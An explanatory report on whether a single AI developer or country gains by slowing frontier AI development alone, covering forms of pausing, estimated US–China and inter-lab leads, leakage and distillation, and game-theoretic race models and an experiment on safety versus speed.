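# Slowing AI alone: what one developer or country gains and loses

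## What slowing alone means and who could do it

A unilateral slowdown in artificial intelligence (AI) is a delay, pause or limit that one developer or country adopts without any assurance that its rivals will do the same. The subject mainly concerns the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, and the few developers able to build them. The best-known call for a slowdown came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, urged all laboratories to jointly pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but no laboratory paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to the fact that no laboratory could be confident the others would follow. One party can slow down without that confidence, but what this would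 achieve is disputed.

*When AI builds itself*, an essay published on 4 June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, makes a case against slowing alone. It discusses recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that design and build their own more capable successors. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote it, granted that one laboratory could pause immediately, but thought this would accomplish much less than an agreed pause because "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they found missing. They also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Critics replied that Favaro and Clark assumed everyone else would behave the same, when a leading company's pause might change what rivals and governments do.

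The same disagreement exists at the level of countries. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts and policy plans, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes that the United States pause first and then negotiate. If China proves determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it can without losing to China.

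In June, Anthropic said it "expects" that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and if systems existed to check. This was a conditional commitment, and ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* points out that it was not a promise to pause. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was not offering to slow down first either. It had argued the day before that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single laboratory should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

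### Forms of slowing

A developer can slow down at several points between the first training run and the finished product, and how much of its work continues depends on which point it chooses.

A release delay keeps a finished model from the public, or from most customers, for longer than business reasons require. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. This held back customers and would-be attackers but not Anthropic, whose researchers were already using the model. In March the company had polled 130 people across its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without any AI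 model. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower, but even a much smaller gain would mean that the unreleased model was speeding up work on the next one.

Some developers restrict a few dangerous abilities to customers they have vetted and sell the rest more widely. OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes, and offers the public the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.2.

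Limits on internal use restrict work that a developer can continue while it delays a model's release. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems, so keeping a new model from the company's own researchers could slow development of the next one. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses newly trained models that advance its capabilities to help develop more powerful ones. Older models and products already on sale stay in use during such a wait. Outsiders would also find it very hard to check whether the company kept to it.

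A training pause stops or postpones the training of new models. It may cover all training or only pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. When Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, its smaller research projects continued. Such a postponement delays the next model, but research done in the meantime can make the eventual training run more efficient, so frontier progress may be delayed by less than the length of the pause. A pause also does not guarantee that the developer will spend the time on safety. After the pauses in summer 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

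A developer can also pledge to stop under stated conditions, which does not slow its work at the time of the pledge. The condition may concern danger. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but adds that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The condition may instead concern rivals, as in Anthropic's June statement, in which case the developer makes the pledge alone but does not expect to slow alone. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but a company that pledges alone usually decides all three itself.

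A national rule binds every developer in a country, including those that would never have volunteered. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by jurisdiction, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within one. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's proposed American legislation would let regulators block internal training and internal deployment as well as commercial release. Under a national rule, companies in the country don't have to trust one another to slow down, but the country is still slowing alone while laboratories elsewhere keep working. Companies may also leave. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, observed that private AI developers can generally relocate easily, so national regulation may lead governments to compete for them.

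American law gives companies a further reason to act alone if they act at all. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts ordinarily condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification for it. Felstead sees little legal risk in a company pausing on its own, because it has agreed to nothing. A formal pact among laboratories is riskier, because the features that would make it work, such as commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, are also evidence that an agreement exists. Felstead shares Anthropic's view that one laboratory's pause would achieve little, but companies' lawyers may advise against the kind of pause he thinks useful. A statute would remove most of this difficulty, since obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy.

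### Who is at the frontier

At the start of December 2026, three American companies lead the field: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each released a new flagship model in November. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a rotating cast of dozens of strong Chinese developers rather than a single leader. The United States and, some distance behind, China are therefore the countries that could directly hold back frontier models by deciding to slow.

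How long a developer or country can slow down without being overtaken depends on its lead, meaning the time a rival would need, at its present pace, to match the leader's current capabilities. Amodei estimates that the gap between the leading American companies is often only a few months and that the gap between American and Chinese models is six to twelve. Tom's Hardware cites lower estimates of the Chinese gap. Mozilla put it at three to six months in September, for models whose weights anyone can download, and the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven for one pair of models. Tom's Hardware also suggests that tighter chip controls may widen the gap to nine months. By any of these estimates, an American company has a shorter lead than the United States does. A six-month pause could let another American firm take first place from Anthropic but still leave the United States level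 with China or ahead.

### Why each side fears slowing alone

Askell and colleagues describe unsafe racing between AI companies as a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. They count a company as cooperating when it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which can include delaying a release. The table applies their scheme to slowing. Each cell gives developer A's payoff first and developer B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order and spacing matter.

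| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers prefer the top left cell, where both slow and each gets 3, to the bottom right, where both race and each gets 1. Yet A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B slows and 1 instead of 0 if B races. More trust in B doesn't change this, because if A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is always larger. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the laboratories' position in the summer of 2026. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", for an international framework able to slow development. Signatories acknowledged that competitive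 pressure kept any one laboratory from slowing alone.

The payoff of 4 for racing while the other side slows has to change. Suppose that racing by either developer brings some chance of a catastrophe that would strike both, and let L be the expected loss, the catastrophe's probability multiplied by its cost. Subtracting L from every payoff except the one where both slow leaves 4 − L for racing against a rival that slows. Once L is greater than 1, that is less than the 3 each gets from slowing together. Each developer will then slow if it thinks the probability p that the other will slow is above 1/L. If L is 2, A has to think B more likely than not to slow, while if L is 4, any probability above one in four is enough.

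*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, works out a fuller version for two states. Each state either pauses or races, and the risk of catastrophe from racing is set at 15 per cent, based on expert surveys. If fear of the rival's advantage outweighs fear of catastrophe, the only stable outcome is a race. The paper calls this case Preemption, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma. As the harm from losing control of an AI system rises, the states can move into a case called Trust, where both would rather pause together than race together but each still fears pausing alone. Preemption dominates when the two are nearly level, which is a worrying result for companies a few months apart. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a stable pause easier to reach. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium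 currently looks limited, but they draw hope from signs that governments, experts and the public are coming to see the danger as greater.

Outsiders can't easily tell which of the two games the laboratories are playing. A developer playing Trust would say that it will slow if others do, and mean it, but one in a prisoner's dilemma has every reason to say the same and then race. Anthropic's conditional commitment is compatible with either game, and its insistence on verification makes sense in both.

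The distinction matters most for a developer that visibly slows first. In the table as printed, B responds to A's slowing by racing, because B gets 4 for racing and 3 for slowing, and A loses the lead. If racing also carries an expected loss of 2, B gets only 2 for racing, so it slows too.

If B races regardless, fear of catastrophe is not enough to justify slowing alone. A gets 0 − L by slowing and 1 − L by racing, so slowing is worse by 1 however large L is. This is a simplified version of Anthropic's argument, and it assumes that B's racing is just as dangerous whether or not A has slowed. If A's restraint lowers the shared risk, by giving safety research more time or by taking one hurried developer out of the race, then slowing alone is better for A once the expected loss falls by more than 1, which is what A loses by falling behind. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a frontrunner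 with a high probability of winning may pause even though the laggard races on. But if a careful developer drops back and a careless one takes its place, the expected loss rises.

Which of these holds depends on four things. The first is how much later dangerous capabilities first appear anywhere in the world if one party slows. The second is whether rivals speed up, keep their pace or relax once the pressure from the leader eases. The third is what influence the slower party gives up over customers, researchers, industry practice and government. The fourth is whether others also slow, by choice or because a government makes them.

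## How far one developer's pause delays the frontier

If rivals carry on exactly as before, a pause by the leading developer directly delays the frontier by the length of the pause or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter. Suppose developer A is L months ahead of its nearest rival, B, and stops for D months before resuming at its old pace. B reaches the level where A stopped after L months. If A resumes before then, it still gets to every new capability first, but D months later than it would have. If A resumes after that, B gets there first, L months later than A would have.

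Suppose developer A leads developer B by three months and stops work for six weeks from 1 January. When A resumes in mid-February, B is still six weeks behind, so each new frontier advance arrives six weeks late and A has lost half its lead.

If A stops for six months instead, B catches up on 1 April and keeps going. A capability that A would have reached on 1 May first appears at B on 1 August, three months late. The last three months of the stop add nothing to that delay, but they put A three months behind B by the time A resumes on 1 July.

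If B stops for six weeks and A does not, the direct delay is zero, because A reaches each new capability on the same day as it would have otherwise. B's stop does lengthen A's lead to four and a half months, provided no third developer is closer than that, so a later stop by A could cause a longer delay. But each stop by A uses up some of its lead. With a three-month lead, A can stop for six weeks twice, and a third stop delays nothing unless A has pulled ahead again in between.

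Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. If the company leads in unreleased models as well as public ones, a six-week pause delays the frontier by at most six weeks. The delay is probably shorter, because the smaller research still under way will recover some of the lost time, though by no means all of it, as Amodei acknowledges (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

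WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week pause holds back about as much progress as a three-month pause would have in late 2025.

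### How large the leads are

Amodei estimates that the gap between American developers is a few months, which is why he calls a six-week delay "substantial". There is little other evidence of the gap's size. In October he wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Amodei has data that outsiders lack, but he also has an interest in making his company's sacrifice look large.

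Researchers have studied the gap between American and Chinese models more. Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, it measures how long ago the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model does on that day, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four months to fourteen, the time it took a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4.

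Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, which anyone can download, while the most capable American models are closed. The gap between closed and open models is therefore largely the gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months, or eight points on the index, since January 2026, up from an earlier estimate of three months and seven points. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers only cyber abilities. It found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

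Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, outperformed GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Chris McGuire writes in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that a joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind on cyber, although its developer, Moonshot AI, claims it is comparable to the best American models.

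Some measures show almost no gap. Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2026 that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent in October. But a small difference in score can take months to make up. Epoch AI's eight-point gap is only about 5 per cent of a frontier score, yet corresponds to four months.

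The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the benchmark. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks more easily than to private ones, and *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Nearly all these figures describe the past, while the delay formula needs a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did. Suppose the leader took four months to gain its last eight points. A follower eight points behind that gains points half as fast needs eight months to catch up, so a pause could delay the frontier by up to eight months rather than four.

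### Why public releases are a poor guide

Epoch AI and AISI date models by their release, but a training pause affects models that nobody outside the company has seen. Suppose developer A releases each model as soon as it is ready, while B tests each one for four months first. If B releases its models two months after A's equivalents, B finished them two months before A did. A pause by A would then not delay the frontier, even though A would be two months ahead by release date and first in every published ranking.

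ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail US models by seven months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are the writer's personal estimate.

Releases are also irregular. Under Epoch AI's method, the measured gap grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops all at once. Much of the four-to-fourteen-month range may reflect when companies chose to release their models.

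To measure the lead that matters, an outsider would need internal results from at least two companies on the same tests, but METR's review covered only Anthropic. Even the length of a pause is hard to check because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date.

### Leakage

Leakage is the part of a slowdown's effect that is lost because customers, staff, money or computing power move to rivals and speed them up. Suppose A leads B by three months, and A's stop makes B 10 per cent faster for as long as it lasts. A six-week stop still delays the frontier by the full six weeks, because B does not catch up in time, though leakage shortens A's remaining lead by a few days. A six-month stop delays the frontier by 2.4 months instead of 3, because B gains an extra 0.6 months.

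The 10 per cent is only an illustration, and there is little evidence on the true figure. Investors did not pull their money out when Anthropic announced its postponement, and its share price rose by 15.9 per cent that day. But Tech Trenches notes that some funds had to buy the stock because an index provider was adding it to its global indexes on the same day. Anthropic had warned in its stock market prospectus that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

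Customers had little reason to leave immediately, since Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier and kept selling it. They will have more reason if the next model comes late. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security and is transferring more than 100 other employees. A company that reassigns its staff during a pause loses fewer of them to rivals than one that sends them home.

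Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* quotes Nora Belrose's objections to a pause. She expected the least safety-conscious researchers to move to laboratories in countries that had not paused. If only one company pauses, its researchers can join a competitor without emigrating or even changing city, and its customers can switch to several close substitutes in the same country. Leakage is therefore probably larger when one company pauses than when a whole country does. ChinaTalk argues that revenue lost by American laboratories in a national slowdown would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

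A pause can also lose some of its effect after it ends. Chips keep improving during the pause, so the developer may resume with more computing power than before and quickly make up part of the lost progress. *Pause For Thought* describes this as a danger of industry-wide pauses, because several months of gradual progress could arrive in one jump.

### Losing a leader to imitate

A pause also deprives rivals of help from the leader. They adopt its published methods, train on its models' outputs, and learn from its successes which approaches are worth the money. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". If rivals depend on the leader, they will slow down when it stops, and the delay will be longer than the formula gives.

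Proof that something works can help others reproduce it, even without the details. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners matched once one had shown it was possible. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less computing power.

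Training on another model's outputs, or distillation, gives followers more direct help. A follower can choose its questions to build particular skills, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026). In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. *Keeping up with the GPTs* calculates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of one reasoning model's ability to another.

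The same essay tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower use several times less computing power. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one of the methods behind that result, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. According to the essay, copying probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. A follower still has to run its own trial-and-error training, and if a new run takes three months, the leader advances further in that time.

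The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated the effect in months, and ChinaTalk summarises its calculation. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. The institute then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, that distillation cuts the 13-month lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain more than this, because they can also buy older training data cheaply, pick up research ideas and steal secrets.

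These numbers give a rough range for how far the frontier would slip if every American developer stopped for more than a year. The delay would be about seven months if Chinese laboratories kept their present pace, and might be about 13 months if they lost every benefit of following American developers. It would probably fall between the two, because they could still copy models already on sale.

The correction is much smaller when only one developer stops. A Chinese company that trained on Claude's outputs can train on those of OpenAI's or Google's models instead. OpenAI and Google are also the companies most likely to overtake Anthropic, and they are not short of computing power. They might lose the benefit of Anthropic's ideas and of its proof that an expensive method works, but the Institute for Progress estimated only what Chinese laboratories gain, so its estimate doesn't cover this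 loss. Imitation therefore adds most to the delay from a pause when the leader is well ahead, and least when several developers are nearly level, as they are now.

Several writers think distillation is overrated. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, grants that it gives a new model a good start in reasoning but denies that it is the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that distillation can produce large gains in chosen areas, but that the impact of the campaigns Anthropic described is very mixed.

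The disagreement is about why Chinese models have stayed a fairly steady few months behind. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy think tank, attributes the steady lag to copying, with each Chinese release following a few months after the model it draws on. *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests instead that the lag has held steady because the gap in computing power has. A halt across the whole American frontier would slow Chinese laboratories markedly if copying explains the lag, but much less if computing power does.

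The autumn of 2026 offered a partial test of whether Chinese models keep up mainly by copying. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says that its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. If copying were the main driver, Chinese models should now fall further behind, and late-November rankings do show a wide gap. But American officials tightened the rules on renting chips in the same months, and Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because it lacks chips. The ranking method also changed, so the wider gap doesn't settle whether copying was the main driver.

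A release delay also affects imitators sooner than a training pause does, because it immediately keeps the newest outputs from them. During a training pause, existing models stay on sale, so followers can keep copying them until they have learned what they can.

### Spending the lead near a dangerous threshold

A lead allows only a limited delay, so some writers want the leader to save its pause for when the time would be most useful. *Pause For Thought*, which summarises a debate held in 2023, calls this the surgical pause. Safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so a month of work just before AI becomes dangerous should achieve more than a month several years earlier. Under this proposal, a leader that is two years ahead at that point would stop for just under two years and resume before its rival catches up. The leading laboratory could in theory do this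 without anyone else's agreement.

In early 2025, Amodei proposed that the United States use export controls to hold a two-year lead over China and use part of that time to work on safeguards, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. His latest estimate of the lead is six to twelve months, which leaves much less time for safeguards, and a company acting alone has even less.

The plan depends on knowing the lead, and overestimating it has different consequences from underestimating it. Suppose a developer believes it is three months ahead and stops for three months, but its true lead could be anywhere from one to five months. If the lead was five months, the developer delays the frontier by the full three months and is still two months ahead. If it was one month, the developer delays the frontier by only one month and returns two months behind. A developer determined to stay in front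 would have to plan for the shortest plausible lead and stop for only one month, forgoing up to four months of possible delay. Supporters of the surgical pause recommend being very conservative about both the lead and the threshold.

Waiting to use a lead is also risky. A rival may release a model that erases the lead before the leader has used any of it, and the leader may not recognise the threshold until it has passed it. Anthropic's postponement uses some of its lead now, when Amodei thinks AI "may be capable" of building its own successor in the near future, as Tech Trenches quotes him. The company will have less of a lead left if it later develops a more dangerous model, unless it pulls ahead again.

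The lead will probably be hardest to estimate near the threshold. *Keeping up with the GPTs* predicts that developers with the most computing power may soon gain more from using AI in their own research, which could widen their lead. But if all the leading companies speed up together, a rival covers the same difference in capability in fewer months. A three-month lead today would shrink to six weeks if both the leader and its rival doubled their pace.

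## How rivals respond in models and experiments

A pause improves safety less if rivals take more risks during it. A developer that sees a competitor slow down may feel less hurried and test its own models for longer. It may instead see a chance to win and cut its testing short, or decide that the danger has fallen and take less care. Frontier companies have slowed down only a few times, all recently, so most of the evidence comes from game theory and one experiment with paid volunteers.

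Precautions are complements if more care by one developer makes care more worthwhile for the other, and substitutes if it makes care less worthwhile. Which they are depends partly on how a disaster would come about. Suppose a serious mistake by either of two developers, A and B, would cause a disaster, and each has a 50 per cent chance of avoiding such a mistake. If B raises its chance to 90 per cent, the chance of avoiding disaster rises by 20 points, from 25 to 45 per cent. If A is already at 90 per cent, the same improvement by B adds 36 points, from 45 to 81 per cent, so precautions are complements in this case.

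Now suppose that one safety method would protect everybody, whoever finds it, and that each developer has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. B again gains 20 points by raising its chance to 90 per cent, because the chance that at least one developer succeeds rises from 75 to 95 per cent. But if A already has a 90 per cent chance, B's extra effort raises the joint chance by only 4 points, from 95 to 99 per cent, and B may well leave the work to A.

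This leaves out B's own desire to win the race. If A slows down, that changes both B's chance of winning and what B gains by cutting corners.

### A race between ability and caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws an ability at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that took no precautions is certain to cause one.

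A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams are racing and none knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its level of precautions, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams and the same µ and e, it is 80 per cent.

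In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams and µ = 2, a team that takes full precautions whatever its rival does has a one-in-eight chance of winning if the rival takes none. Armstrong and colleagues do not work out this case, but the result follows from their rules. The careful team's score is its ability minus 1, so it wins only if its ability is more than 1 above the rival's. If the two abilities are plotted along the sides of a 2-by-2 square, the careful team wins in a corner triangle with two sides of length 1. The triangle has an area of ½ and the square an area of 4, so the chance is one in eight.

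For other ranges of ability, the chance is (µ − 1)²/(2µ²). It is zero when µ is 1, because even the largest advantage in ability cannot then offset the disadvantage of taking full precautions. It approaches one half as µ grows and the outcome depends more on ability.

The rival's lack of precautions is an assumption, though. The model predicts that a rival that wants to win but would get nothing from a disaster will instead choose the level of precaution that benefits it most against a fully careful opponent. The table compares the two kinds of rival for e = 1. Everything except the second column is a new calculation from the model's rules.

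| Range of ability, µ | Disaster risk if neither team commits itself | Careful team's chance against a rival with no precautions | Precaution a self-interested rival chooses | Careful team's chance against that rival | Disaster risk with that rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0.82 | 33% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 6% | 0.90 | 44% | 5% |
| 2 | 0% | 13% | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 1 | 50% | 0% |

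When µ is 1, the rival responds to the careful team's commitment by raising its precautions from 0.5 to 0.82. The rival is now the likely winner, so it has more to lose from a disaster and less need to cut corners. Precautions are complements here, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 12 per cent.

The careful team's own expected payoff also rises, from ¼ to ⅓. It wins one race in three instead of one in two, but its wins never end in disaster. The commitment works only if the rival believes it. Once the rival has settled on 0.82, the careful team would gain by quietly lowering its own precautions, and a rival that expects this has no reason to be so careful.

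The result changes if every team knows every other team's ability. The strongest team then always wins, but its lead over the second team, Δ, limits how careful it can be. To overtake a leader with precaution s, the second team would have to cut its own precaution to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), so it gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no more than Δ/e. With e = 1, reducing the lead from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the leader's maximum precaution from 0.6 to 0.2 and doubles the risk of disaster from 40 to 80 per cent.

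In the model, a leader should spend its lead on precautions. If it instead stops its research without becoming more careful, its lead shrinks, and whoever is in front afterwards has less room for caution. Frontier companies publish enough test results for rivals to estimate one another's abilities, but they hide their newest AI systems, so their situation lies somewhere between the two versions of the model.

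### Races in which players copy success

In Armstrong's model, teams race once and calculate perfectly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population in which players meet in pairs, race over many rounds, and tend to copy whoever is doing well. In each round, the two players share a benefit of 4 from the products they sell. Playing safe reduces a player's payoff by 1 per round. Unsafe players avoid this loss and move faster, one and a half times as fast in the main example, but they may lose everything in a setback. They also lose a round's benefit if they are caught cutting corners. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000.

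If the race lasts only 100 rounds, the prize matters far more than the sales. Measured per round, the prize is worth more to a player who finishes sooner. If it is worth 1 to a player who wins alone at the safe speed, two safe players get ½ each, and a safe player who meets an unsafe one gets nothing. The unsafe player gets 1.5(1 − p) against a safe one, where p is the chance of a setback, and half of that against another unsafe one.

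When p exceeds 33 per cent, everyone would be better off if all played safe. But safe play spreads only if it does better than unsafe play against an even mix of safe and unsafe players, which requires p to exceed 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between these figures the dilemma zone, where players copy one another into unsafe play although all would do better being safe. Below 33 per cent, unsafe play is good for everyone in the model, because a player who suffers a setback loses no more than its own winnings. That conclusion would not apply to a disaster that killed bystanders. Han and colleagues find that the short-race results still hold when the racers share the damage.

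The same payoffs show how a single rival would respond to a player who switches to safe development. If the player stays unsafe, the rival always earns more by being unsafe too. If the player switches, the rival earns ½ by being safe and 1.5(1 − p) by being unsafe, where p is the risk, so it does better to be safe only if p is above 67 per cent. Slowing alone would therefore lead the rival to slow down too at a risk of 70 per cent, but at 50 per cent the rival would earn more by continuing to race.

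Safe play is also harder to sustain in larger groups. With more teams in a short race, the dilemma zone widens until there is no zone left where safe play wins unaided, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

Long races favour caution because sales matter more than the prize when supremacy is a million rounds away. Safe players then take over at a setback risk of 60 per cent, a level at which everyone would play unsafe in the short race. Conditionally safe players, who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move, also do well in long races but make no difference in short ones. A company that expects recursive self-improvement to settle the contest within two years is in something like the short race, and has more reason to exploit a rival's pause than one that expects to compete for customers for decades.

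### Players who are always safe

A developer that slows down regardless of what others do resembles what researchers call a zealot, a player whose strategy never changes. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, added safety zealots to the race model of Han and colleagues and varied who competed with whom. In some simulations every player raced every other. In others, 1,000 players raced those they were linked to in a network, where most players had a few links and a few hubs had very many.

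In the uneven networks, a few zealots greatly reduced unsafe play if they occupied the hubs. Cimpeanu and colleagues modelled a short race with a 50 per cent risk of disaster, well inside the dilemma zone, and turned the best-connected players into zealots first. Unsafe play among the remaining players fell sharply, then levelled off as less connected players were converted. Starting with moderately connected players produced no such drop. In a long race, one zealot, 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone play safe if placed in the largest hub.

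Zealots had very little effect on the others when everyone raced everyone, even when they made up a tenth of the population. Zealots also failed in the uneven networks when there were too few of them, and giving them extra funding or speed helped only slightly. In long races with little risk, zealots did harm by the model's standard because they discouraged useful innovation.

Hubs are influential because the model scores each player by adding up its payoffs from all its races, so a hub earns a high score and its neighbours copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's score by its number of links, the uneven networks behaved almost like the even ones. A safe hub therefore changes others' behaviour by looking successful, and a company that is losing customers during a pause might not look successful.

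Frontier AI development looks more like the case in which zealots failed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete for many of the same customers and researchers, and each can watch the other two directly. A leading company may have more influence over the smaller developers, cloud providers and business customers around it, which is closer to the position of a hub, but those firms do not determine how fast frontier models advance.

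### An experiment with 338 volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online volunteers in a similar race and told each to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

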